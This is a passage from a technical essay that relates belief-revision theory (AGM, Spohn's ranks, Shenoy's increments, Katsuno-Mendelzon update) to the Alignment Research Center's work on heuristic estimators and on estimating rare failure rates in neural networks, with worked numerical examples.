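| S, ¬X, ¬R | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| S, ¬X, R | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| ¬S, X, R | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| S, X, R | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬S, ¬X, ¬R | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| **Belief about R (firmness)** | R (1) | ¬R (1) | R (2) | R (3) | R (2) |

When S arrives, the best S-world has rank 1, so all three S-worlds move down by 1. The best world without S has rank 0, so all three worlds without S move up by 2. The other steps work the same way.

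Both orders lead to the same beliefs, S, X and R, and to the same ranks, so the agent will respond the same way to anything it learns later. None of the three rules for reordering worlds achieved this.

The two orders agree because the ranks of S and X add in the first column. S has rank 1, X has rank 2, and the best world with both has rank 3. Spohn calls two sentences independent when ranks add like this for them and their negations, much as probabilities multiply for independent events. Learning S therefore leaves X at rank 2, and learning X leaves S at rank 1, so each input moves the worlds by the same amount whenever it arrives. S and R are not independent, since their ranks are 1 and 0 but the best world with both has rank 2. Under Parikh's axiom, which defines relevance by vocabulary, S and R were unrelated.

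Ranks also solve Booth and Chandler's puzzle about the party, in which an agent expects neither Pam nor Sam to go, then learns that Pam is going, and then that Sam is. "Neither goes" has rank 0, and "only Pam" and "only Sam" have rank 1 each. If the agent thinks that Pam and Sam are strangers, "both go" has rank 2, the sum of those two ranks. If it thinks they avoid each other, "both go" has a higher rank, say 5. The ordering of the four possibilities is the same in both cases. The agent accepts each piece of news with firmness 2. If it thinks they are strangers, it concludes that both are going. If it thinks they avoid each other, "both go" is at 4 and "only Sam" at 3 after the news about Pam, so when it learns that Sam is going, it concludes that Pam has changed her plans.

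### Results and increments

"Accept S with firmness 2" describes where a belief should end up. That causes trouble when two inputs concern the same sentence, and the simplest illustration comes from probability. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, handles evidence that changes the probability of E without making E certain. If the new probability of E is q, then for any H

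new P(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | ¬E).

If one observation leads the agent to set P(E) to 0.8 and a later one leads it to set P(E) to 0.3, P(E) ends at 0.3. In the reverse order, it ends at 0.8. Either way, the earlier observation has no effect on the final value of P(E).

The alternative is to describe how strong each piece of evidence is. A Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if E is true, divided by its probability if E is false, and it multiplies the odds on E. Starting from even odds, a factor of 4 leads to a probability of 0.8, and a factor of 3/7 leads to 0.3. The two together multiply the odds by 12/7, so P(E) ends at 12/19, or about 0.63, in either order. (This assumes that neither piece of evidence affects how likely the other is once one knows whether E is true.)

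So an instruction to set P(E) to 0.3 represents different evidence depending on the starting probability. Moving from even odds takes a Bayes factor of 3/7, while moving from 0.8 takes a factor of 3/28, which is four times as strong. Jeffrey's rule depends on order in this example because reversing the instructions changes the evidence they represent.

Shenoy worked out the same distinction for ranks. He represents each piece of evidence as a ranking function, adds it to the agent's ranks world by world, and then lowers all the ranks equally so that the best world has rank 0. The order in which the evidence is added doesn't affect the result. He also shows that every change made by Spohn's rule can be made by adding some ranking function, so the two rules can produce the same changes and differ only in how one describes the input.

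In one of Shenoy's examples, someone wakes with no idea whether it is snowing. At 6:00 the radio announces snow, and he believes it with firmness 1. At 6:05 he looks out, and although it is still dark, it seems not to be snowing, so he believes with firmness 1 that it isn't. In the reverse order, he would end up believing that it is snowing. Shenoy doesn't consider this a problem, because the events happened in only one order and the opinion at 6:05 already takes the radio into account. Described as increments, the look out of the window shifted his belief by 2, with 1 canceling the effect of the radio and 1 making him believe it wasn't snowing. If it had shifted his belief by only 1, he would have had no opinion.

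This is consistent with the proof in the last section that conflicting inputs always produce different beliefs in different orders, because that proof assumed Success and increments do not guarantee Success. A Bayes factor of 4 raises odds of 1 to 100 only to 4 to 100, so the agent still thinks E improbable. One of the six numerical rules that Camargo compares works this way. It adds 1 to the rank of every world where the new sentence is false. An agent with the ranked table that learns S by this rule ends up with no view on S, and believes S only after a second input of the same strength. Camargo concludes that the rule closest to the idea behind AGM is a numerical version of lexicographic revision, which moves every ¬p-world beyond every p-world.

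Increments also make it easy to withdraw an argument. In the alarm example, S moved the S-worlds 3 places relative to the others. If the analysis behind S fails after X has arrived, the agent moves them back by 3, and the result is the column for X alone. Shenoy recommends such subtraction for retracting an earlier inference without disturbing conclusions reached by other means. Subtraction also works when two separate analyses support S and both fail. If each counts for 3, the agent believes S with firmness 2 after one and 5 after both. When one fails, the agent still believes S with firmness 2, and when the other fails, it returns to ¬S and R, which an AGM agent with no record of the arguments could not do.

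Increments can double-count arguments. If the second analysis is the same derivation in a different notation, it should add nothing, but its increment still adds 3. Setting a firmness to 2 twice has the same effect as doing it once, but the order of such updates matters, whereas the order of increments does not. Christiano and colleagues require a heuristic estimator to be unaffected by order or repetition. An agent that works with increments would first have to remove duplicates, which is easy for exact copies but much harder for arguments that partly overlap, like the two estimates of the weight of Hamiltonian cycles.

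### What ranks cannot count

The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true, while its rank is the lowest rank among those worlds. Spohn compares probabilities to a fight over territory, where every team member adds weight, and ranks to a race, where a team does as well as its best member.

Ranks are unsuitable for adding up small risks. Spohn explains the similarity between ranks and probabilities by treating rank n as a probability of the order of i<sup>n</sup>, where i is infinitely small. For a rough version with real numbers, let i be 1/10, so that a probability of 0.1% has rank 3. Suppose a network's inputs fall into 1,000 classes, each with an independent 0.1% chance of containing a failure. "This class contains a failure" has rank 3 for each class, and "some class contains a failure" also has rank 3. The agent therefore believes that the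 whole network is free of failures exactly as firmly as it believes that a single class is, even though the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

On the same scale, most of the Fermat revisions don't change the rank. All five estimates, from 2.8% down to 1.4% and back up to 2.2%, round to rank 2, and only the 0.01% after many checks reaches rank 4. A finer scale would separate the five, but taking the lowest rank instead of adding probabilities would be a worse approximation, because many worlds of nearly equal probability would together get the same rank as one of them.

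Ranks don't remove the problem with Vacuity either. Spohn acknowledges in *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples* that his rule entails all the standard AGM axioms for revision and contraction, so the counterexamples to those axioms apply to it too. An agent that believes R and has no view on S still believes R after learning S, however firmly it accepts S.

Ranks handle sequences of changes and withdrawals of beliefs better than plain belief sets do, and they are better at recording which beliefs bear on which. Probabilities are better at anything that involves adding up, and estimating a failure rate is mostly adding up. Conditioning cannot move a probability away from 0 or 1, which is a defect, but it mainly affects agents who assign those values to conclusions that are still open to revision.

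### Where would the numbers come from?

Both theories need a starting state and a strength for each input. Spohn says that his rule does not supply the strength. It describes how the rest of an agent's state should adjust once its attitude to the evidence has changed, and he holds that it makes no sense to ask whether that first change was rational. This is reasonable for perception, where someone glances out of a window and becomes slightly less confident that there is snow, but it is a serious omission for an estimator, whose main task is to work out how far an argument should move the estimate.

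Spohn's *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* shows how to reconstruct an agent's ranking function from how it gives up beliefs one after another. The reconstruction is unique except for the choice of unit, as with measuring length in feet or metres. But the method requires an agent that is already disposed to give up beliefs in this way, so it can describe a good estimator but not help anyone build one.

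An agent's initial ranking can also be built by adding up separate ones, as Shenoy does. In his example, "most Republicans are not pacifists" adds 1 to the rank of every world with a Republican pacifist, and "most Quakers are pacifists" adds 2 to the rank of every world with a Quaker who is not a pacifist. An agent that learns that a stranger is a Republican then believes he is not a pacifist. If it learns that he is also a Quaker, it believes he is a pacifist.

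The alarm table can be split up in the same way. It adds 1 for S, 2 for X, 3 for ¬R when neither S nor X holds, and 1 for R when S holds without X. The first two numbers measure how surprising each connection would be. The last two measure how firmly the agent trusts two calculations, which put the alarm rate at 0.1% without any connection and 1% with S alone. Someone has to estimate those rates before the ranking can be built.

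A Bayesian would need a prior probability for each possible connection. This is simple for a single connection: with a 1% prior for S, and independence otherwise, the alarm rate starts at about 0.109% and rises to 1% when the agent learns S, which is close to what the estimator does. For a whole network, the Bayesian would need a joint prior over all connections among the units. That prior would also have to treat facts that follow from the known weights as uncertain, which ordinary probability theory does not allow.

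Number theorists have something like a prior for the primes. Harald Cramér's model replaces the primes with a random set that contains each whole number x with probability 1/ln x. One could treat each argument as a proof that the primes have a certain property, and consider only random sets with that property. Christiano and colleagues point out that this would let someone reach any conclusion.

Conditioning on a true statement can make an agent nearly certain of something false. Suppose an agent models the primes as a random set and learns that "either the members of the set below 100 are exactly the primes below 100, or the set contains no two members that differ by 2 between 1,000,000 and 1,001,000." The statement is true of the actual primes because its first half is. For a random set, the first half has a probability below 10<sup>−20</sup> and the second has a probability of about 0.5%,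 so almost every random set that satisfies the statement does so through its second half. The agent therefore becomes nearly certain that there are no twin primes in that range, although 1,000,037 and 1,000,039 are both prime.

If the agent also conditions on the first half alone, the probability of the second half goes back to 0.5%. Every step validly conditions on a true statement, and the answer depends on which true statements the agent has been given. Christiano and colleagues want a method that accepts corrections like those for divisibility by 2 and 3 but rejects tricks like this. At present, mathematicians judge informally when a random model applies.

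## What laws should an estimator of network behaviour obey, and does any algorithm obey them?

AGM theory pairs a list of postulates with constructions that satisfy them, such as plausibility orderings. Christiano and colleagues proposed six conditions for heuristic estimators in 2022, before there was a construction that satisfied them. Below, G(Y; Π) is the estimate that an estimator G returns for a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π.

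| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | G(c; Π) = c | A number that is already written out keeps its value. |
| Linearity | G(aY + bZ; Π) = a G(Y; Π) + b G(Z; Π) | Estimates add up in the same way as the quantities. |
| Respect for proofs | Given a proof that Y ≥ 0, some argument π ensures G(Y; Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π | A proved bound holds whatever other arguments arrive. |
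| Irrelevant arguments | G(Y; Π and π) = G(Y; Π) if π has no bearing on Y | An argument about something else changes nothing. |
| Repetition and order | G(Y; Π) depends only on which arguments Π contains | Shuffling or repeating the arguments changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | G(YZ; Π) = G(Y; Π) × G(Z; Π) if nothing in Π relates Y and Z | Without a known connection, multiply. |

Two of the six laws are informal because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant to a quantity or when a set of arguments does not relate two quantities.

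Even plausible estimators can violate linearity. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds it has. Let p and q be two bits so hard to analyse that we can prove only that their product pq lies between 0 and 1. The estimator then returns 1/2 for pq, and likewise for p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). These four estimates add up to 2, but the products themselves must add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0. An estimator of failure rates also needs linearity, because if an analyst splits a network's inputs into classes, the estimated failures in each class have to add up to the estimated failures overall.

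### Unpredictable errors

Linearity and respect for proofs are not enough to determine how an estimator should behave. An algorithm for circuits in Eric Neyman's 2024 thesis satisfies both. It lists every equation and inequality that the estimates must obey and solves them together, but uninformative arguments can change its answers. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) looks for a further law that would exclude such algorithms, starting from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

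In one example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimate is 90, because each of the twenty digits could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5. An argument that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and an argument that the digit for √102 is 4 then lowers it to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate is 78, the true sum.

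An argument can also give only partial information. A proof that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879 narrows its sixth decimal digit to 5, 6, 7 or 8. These average 6.5, which raises the first estimate to 92.

The estimate fell by 12 in total, but nobody could have predicted the fall from the information available at the start. The law of *iterated estimation* expresses this:

G(G(Y; Π); Π′) = G(Y; Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.

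The inner estimate uses the larger set of arguments. The outer G has only the smaller set, so its best prediction of the inner estimate must be its present estimate of Y. Before reading anything about √101, the estimator expects its later estimate to be 90. In the alarm example, it must expect to report an alarm rate of 0.1% after reading S, although it then reports 1%. If it expected to report a higher rate, it should already have raised its estimate. Bayesian agents obey the same rule about their future probabilities.

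Although G(Y; Π) is a definite number, the outer G could compute it only by using arguments it has not received, and combining arguments is the hard part of an estimator's work.

*Error orthogonality* extends the idea to other quantities. For any quantities Y and Z, and any sets Π<sub>1</sub> and Π<sub>2</sub> that are both part of Π,

G((Y − G(Y; Π)) × G(Z; Π<sub>1</sub>); Π<sub>2</sub>) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is an estimate of Z that uses no arguments beyond those in Π. If their product had a positive expected value, the estimate of Z would help predict the error, and adding some multiple of it to the estimate of Y would improve the estimate of Y.

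The restriction to parts of Π is necessary. Let Z be the digit for √101. An estimator that has read the argument about √101 expects Y to be 90.5, and knows that without any arguments it would have estimated Y at 90 and Z at 4.5. The difference between the two estimates of Y is 0.5, and its product with the estimate of Z is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. The earlier estimates are not at fault, because they were made without the argument that corrects them.

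Both laws refer to G's estimates of its own output, which causes two problems. First, an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation simply by returning G(Y; Π′) whenever it was given an expression of the form G(Y; Π), however poor its other estimates were. The 2024 paper leaves open whether this is compatible with linearity and respect for proofs. Second, the laws give a designer little help, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the code of G. A useful law would determine the estimates of simple quantities before anyone has written that code.

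### Why accuracy was not the answer

To avoid the self-reference, Christiano and colleagues (2024) tried replacing the outer G with an average over many similar problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor P if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × P is zero over some distribution of quantities Y. This means that adding a multiple of P to the estimate would not reduce its average squared error. Suppose Y is 2c<sub>1</sub> + 3c<sub>2</sub>, where c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c<sub>2</sub> is right on average, but it is not accurate with respect to c<sub>1</sub>, because its error is 2c<sub>1</sub> and the average of 2c<sub>1</sub> × c<sub>1</sub> is 2.

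Accuracy motivates combining arguments by linear regression, with the estimate from each argument as a predictor. The regression finds the weighted sum of the estimates with the smallest average squared error, and that sum is accurate with respect to each predictor. The paper tests this method on two problems.

In one of them, the task is to estimate the average product of n normally distributed variables from their covariances, where the covariance of x and y is the average of xy minus the product of their averages. The exact answer is a sum over all ways of grouping the variables in pairs. Four variables can be paired in three ways, and twenty variables in 654,729,075. An argument gives the total for some of the pairings, chosen so that the total is quick to compute. Combining two such arguments by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues proved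 that counting the shared pairings is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, by encoding a formula in two arguments so that each shared pairing corresponds to one solution.

The proof covers only weighted sums that are exactly accurate. The paper conjectures that no other fast method succeeds either. It also gives an algorithm that estimates the overlap by sampling. The results are approximately accurate, but the running time can grow exponentially when two arguments nearly coincide.

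The other problem is the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, choose one entry from each row and column in every possible way, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3, or 10. There are three simple estimates:

- Treating all entries alike gives 2 × 2.5 × 2.5, or 12.5, since the average entry is 2.5.
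- Using the average of each row gives 2 × 1.5 × 3.5, or 10.5.
- Using the average of each column gives 2 × 2 × 3, or 12.

The rule that combined the two estimates for Hamiltonian cycles gives 10.5 × 12 / 12.5, or 10.08. It never gives a negative result for a table without negative entries, but it is not accurate. Regression is accurate for random tables, but it can return a negative permanent for a table with no negative entries. For example, in a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the overall estimate is positive. Regression subtracts a multiple of the overall estimate, so the result is negative.

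So accuracy favours an impossible answer over a sensible one. It also requires a distribution of problems, and for a single trained network it isn't clear which other networks to average over. Christiano and colleagues stopped proposing accuracy as a substitute for the two earlier laws, and had no other proposal that satisfied them.

### Passing covariances through a circuit

The best-developed algorithm predates these laws. The 2022 paper describes it for circuits that add and multiply real numbers, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1.

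In its simplest form, the algorithm keeps only an estimated mean for each intermediate value. It adds the means for a sum and multiplies them for a product. This applies the presumption of independence to every gate, and it can fail badly. For an input z with mean 0 and variance 1, it estimates the mean of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true mean is 1.

Covariance propagation also estimates how pairs of values vary together. It goes through the circuit in order:

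1. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and its covariance with any other input is 0.
2. For a sum x + y, the means add, and the covariance with any other value w is Cov(x, w) + Cov(y, w).
3. For a product xy, the mean is mean(x) × mean(y) + Cov(x, y).
4. The covariance of xy with another value w is Cov(x, w) × mean(y) + Cov(y, w) × mean(x).

The first three steps are exact if their inputs are right. The fourth is a guess, because the true answer depends on how all three of x, y and w vary together. The algorithm treats them as jointly normal, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the known means and covariances.

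The factors of (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>) × (1 + z<sub>2</sub>), where z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are inputs, have means 0 and 1, so multiplying the means gives an estimate of 0. But both factors contain z<sub>2</sub>, which has variance 1, so their covariance is 1. Adding the covariance gives 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, the exact mean of the product.

Tracking every pair is slow in a large circuit, so an argument lists the pairs to track and the algorithm sets all other covariances to 0. The algorithm combines several arguments by merging their lists. In the example, a complete argument lists three pairs: z<sub>2</sub> with itself, z<sub>2</sub> with 1 + z<sub>2</sub>, and the two factors with each other. Suppose Alice lists only the first two and Bob lists only the third. Alice's argument alone leaves the estimate at 0, because the algorithm never computes the covariance of the factors. Bob's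 alone also leaves it at 0, because the algorithm computes that covariance from others that it has set to 0. Merging the two lists gives an estimate of 1.

The alarm is a harder test. Let a, b and c be 1 when units A, B and C, respectively, are active and 0 otherwise, so the alarm is the product abc. Each has mean 0.1. If A and B are always active together, Cov(a, b) = 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. If B and C are never active together, Cov(b, c) = 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. Suppose S directs the algorithm to Cov(a, b), X directs it to Cov(b, c), and it computes both correctly.

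| Arguments supplied | Estimated mean of ab | Estimated Cov(ab, c) | Estimated alarm rate | Rate it should return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| S | 0.1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| X | 0.01 | −0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| S and X | 0.1 | −0.001 | 0.9% | 0 |

The first three rows are right, but the last is badly wrong. X implies that the alarm never fires, yet adding X to S lowers the estimate only from 1% to 0.9%. An agent that follows the estimate would reject R, the claim that the rate is below 0.5%, while an AGM agent that accepts X must accept R.

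Listing the pair A and C lowers the estimate slightly, to 0.8%, because A coincides with B and so Cov(a, c) is also −0.01. The remaining error comes from the three units together. The *cumulant* of a single value is its mean, and that of a pair is its covariance. For three values, it is the part of their average product that their means and covariances do not account for, which here is −0.008. Cumulant propagation lets an argument list groups of any size. If the argument lists all three units as a group and the algorithm computes their cumulant correctly, the estimate drops to 0.

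### Estimates that no distribution could have

Christiano and colleagues report that cumulant propagation meets every condition on their 2022 list except respect for proofs. The most common failure is a negative estimate for the average of a square.

Take three quantities x, y and z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm knows that Cov(x, y) = 0.9 and Cov(y, z) = 0.9, but no argument lists the pair x and z. Multiplying out the square gives

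E[(x − 2y + z)<sup>2</sup>] = 6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 Cov(x, z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(x, z).

The algorithm sets the unknown covariance of x and z to 0 and returns −1.2 for a quantity that can never be negative. Because x closely follows y and y closely follows z, the covariance of x and z must be between 0.62 and 1. The presumption of independence was a sensible default for x and z on their own, but it contradicts the two facts already given to the algorithm.

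The maximum-entropy estimate avoids the contradiction. It uses the most random distribution that fits the known covariances, which gives Cov(x, z) = 0.9 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.81. The average of the square is then 0.42.

AGM's Consistency postulate rules out the corresponding failure for beliefs, and Grove's construction shows why it is easy to satisfy. An AGM agent always moves to some set of possible worlds, and whatever is true in a possible world is free of contradiction. The maximum-entropy estimate avoids the failure because it comes from an actual probability distribution, under which no square can have a negative average. Covariance propagation with a partial list can fail because it fills in a table of numbers one at a time, and there may be no distribution that has all of them. The table is then like the inconsistent belief base {W, ¬S}, which combined a full description of the network with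 a presumption that the description contradicts.

A contradiction in a belief set implies every sentence. Here the damage is more limited, but it can be harder to notice. The same covariances give an estimate of 2 for the average of (x + z)<sup>2</sup>, which looks plausible, but the true value is between 3.24 and 4 because Cov(x, z) is at least 0.62.

Christiano and colleagues reject the simple fix of replacing every negative estimate of a square with 0, because it throws away everything that went into the estimate and breaks linearity. The estimate for the whole square would be 0, while the estimates for its parts would still add up to −1.2.

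Maximum entropy is a good way to repair covariances, but it is slow in general. Finding the maximum-entropy distribution takes time proportional to the square of the circuit's size, as does tracking every covariance, so keeping only a short list of covariances no longer saves time. There is a quick method for chains, in which each quantity has a known covariance only with its neighbours. For five quantities with variances of 1 and neighbouring covariances of 0.9, the plain algorithm estimates the variance of their alternating sum at an impossible −2.2, while the quick method gives about 1.06.

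In 2022, nobody had an efficient repair for larger groups, where negative squares also appear and sometimes no maximum-entropy distribution exists. Almeida and Casals noted that AGM revision can be intractable as well, but AGM's postulates describe an ideal agent and ignore how much computation it takes to satisfy them. An estimator exists to save computation, so a law that it can obey only in exponential time is of little use.

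### Competing with random sampling

After the 2024 paper, the Center changed what it was looking for. The Alignment Research Center adopted the *matching sampling principle*, which judges an estimator by its error and running time instead of by relations among its estimates. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator G, and every setting of the network's weights has an explanation π, roughly no longer than the weights themselves, such that G meets three conditions for any tolerance ε:

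- G runs in about the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε<sup>2</sup> inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε<sup>2</sup> times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling that many inputs would achieve on average.
- G is mechanistic, meaning that it never assumes that behaviour it has not examined resembles behaviour it has.

The principle splits the network's input into two parts so that the explanation π cannot just state the answer. For each value of the first part, called the context, G has to estimate the network's average output over the other part. The bound applies to G's error averaged over random contexts, and a short explanation has no room for the answers for all of them.

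The principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, because some networks have features that are effectively random, and for those there may be no better method than checking inputs. The Center expects an estimator that always matches sampling to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

The explanation plays the part that arguments played before, except that the Center does not require G to be able to check it. Suppose a training procedure tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one that happens to have an unusually high output. An algorithm that watched the search could report this but could not give a short proof, so G would have to accept the report without checking it. This is close to AGM's Success postulate, under which the agent accepts whatever it learns. It is reasonable if the explanation comes from a trusted program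 that ran alongside training, but not if it comes from a developer with something to hide.

### Wide random networks

In May 2026, the Center had a proof that an algorithm can beat sampling in one setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and passes each result through a simple function such as max(z, 0). Every layer has the same number of units, n, called the width. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. The algorithm receives the weights of one such network and must estimate its average output.

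The algorithm is a version of cumulant propagation. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs and tracks all cumulants for groups of up to K units, rather than only those on a list. It can pass them through a table of weights exactly, but it has to approximate the function max(z, 0) with polynomials, keeping only the first few terms.

In a wide random network, covariances between different units shrink as the width grows but variances do not, so the cut-off works well for pairs of different units and badly for a unit paired with itself. The algorithm therefore handles repeated units separately, and for odd K it also keeps one extra number that summarises the next order of cumulants. When Wu and colleagues removed these two refinements, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

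For a fixed number of layers, the algorithm provably reaches a mean squared error of ε<sup>2</sup> in time proportional to n/ε<sup>2</sup>. Sampling needs time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>, so the algorithm is faster by a factor of about n. The proof assumes that the functions between layers are polynomials and that ε<sup>2</sup> is at most on the order of 1/n<sup>2</sup>.

This kind of theory gives no guarantees for any particular width, so they also tested networks with 256 units per layer. They measured errors against the average of 2<sup>34</sup> (about 17 billion) samples.

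| Hidden layers | Result at width 256, for an equal number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times lower than with sampling |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events. In a network with four hidden layers, they replaced the last function with a threshold, so that the average output was the probability that a value exceeded 3. They allowed the algorithm about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, at about 2 in a million. It beat every other method they tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

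These comparisons count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center, reports that the program often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it. They do not know how to match sampling when the number of layers grows with the width, or when the width stays fixed and the required error goes to zero.

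The theorem also doesn't address most of the 2022 conditions. It bounds the average error over random networks, so the estimate for any one network could still be impossible. And it doesn't test how an estimator revises its estimates, because the algorithm needs no arguments when the weights are independent and random and there are no special connections to point out.

### A stronger conjecture fails

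The weak point in the matching sampling principle is the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. Researchers at the Center hoped to replace it with a condition a computer could check. They conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do better than sampling by a small but definite margin.

They measured the margin by cumulative squared error, the sum of an estimator's squared errors over increasing budgets. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, so its total grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The conjecture was that some estimator always has a finite total. If that were true, one could look for mechanistic estimators by searching for finite totals, which AI systems can do well.

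*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that the conjecture fails. The team had found estimators with finite totals for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model, working in a collaboration between the two organisations, found a counterexample to the general claim. The team verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

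The counterexample applies to a version of the conjecture that limits how many times an estimator may look things up. Extending it to running time may require a standard kind of assumption that certain computations are hard, so Hilton and colleagues call the original conjecture very likely false. The matching sampling principle survives because it requires only a match. They describe the result as a small setback for the principle and a larger one for the hope of finding a simple formal substitute for "mechanistic".

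Even before the counterexample, the substitute had the flaw of admitting methods that its inventors wanted to exclude. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly instead of choosing them at random, often have finite totals too, but they are not mechanistic because they still assume that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. As with accuracy, the formal condition was both too permissive and too strict to hold everywhere.

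### Advice for trained networks

Training makes the problem much harder. The algorithm for random networks works because cumulants of large groups of units are small enough to ignore. Training can make them too large to ignore, since it adjusts all the weights together to produce particular behaviour. The alarm network with both connections shows how this might look on a small scale. Its three-way cumulant is −0.008, almost as large in magnitude as the largest covariance multiplied by the mean of the third unit (0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009). An algorithm that dropped this cumulant would give a probability of 0.8% for an event that never happens.

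The Alignment Research Center therefore expects the estimator to need *advice*, meaning extra information about which larger groups to track. A program would produce the advice during training and adjust it after each training step. The Center compares this to a proof by induction. The base case is random networks, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a method for adjusting the advice after each training step, but that method is missing. The version of the matching sampling principle for trained networks allows the program about as much time as training itself.

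Watching a network train could reveal structure that is hidden in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it on inputs they choose. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless, but an observer who saw each structure form would still know it was there.

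The Alignment Research Center has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the last set of weights. In 2025 its researchers believed they could learn suitable advice alongside training in this case, but they were still working on how to turn the advice into an estimate. They have also considered advice that describes a more structured random process of which the network would be a typical product. According to the Center's more recent research overview, there isn't a single non-trivial problem of this type that its researchers fully understand.

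### When the network itself changes

So far, the network has stayed the same while the arguments about it changed. A training step changes the network, which requires a different operation. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished the two operations in the early 1990s. An agent *revises* its beliefs when it learns more about a fixed world, and *updates* them when it learns that the world has changed.

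In their example, an agent knows that either a book or a magazine, but not both, is on the floor. If it learns that the book was on the floor all along, it should conclude that the magazine was not. If it instead sends in a robot to put the book on the floor, it knows afterwards that the book is there, but the magazine may be there too.

In a revision, the agent keeps the most plausible of the worlds in which the new sentence is true. In an update, it takes each world it considered possible, works out how that world would have changed to make the sentence true, and keeps all the results. Updating therefore violates Vacuity. "The book is on the floor" contradicts nothing the agent believed, yet the agent loses the belief that only one of the two is there.

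The same thing can happen with the alarm. Suppose an agent without access to the weights knows that exactly one of S and X holds.

| What the agent learns | Worlds it considers possible afterwards | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| An analysis shows that A and B coincide in this network | S without X | About 1% |
| A training step has just changed A so that it coincides with B | S without X, or S with X | About 1%, or 0 |

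The training step does not change the relation between B and C, so X is still true if it was true before. An agent that revised its beliefs in the second case would give up X for no reason and might greatly overestimate the alarm rate.

The distinction also limits how far order can be irrelevant. Arguments about one fixed network have no natural order, but training steps do. If one step sets a weight to 1 and the next sets it to 2, the weight ends at 2, whereas swapping them would leave it at 1.

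Katsuno and Mendelzon's agent is uncertain which world it is in, whereas an estimator has the exact weights but doesn't know what they imply, so their theory doesn't determine how the estimator should adjust its advice. The theory can still separate the parts of an old argument that survive a training step from those that don't. The claim "B and C are never active together" may be false in the new network, but a list of pairs to track cannot become false, because it only specifies which covariances the algorithm should compute from the new weights. The list can become incomplete, though, as training creates new connections. Finding the missing connections from scratch after every step would take far longer than training, so the program that maintains the advice has to work out what each step added.
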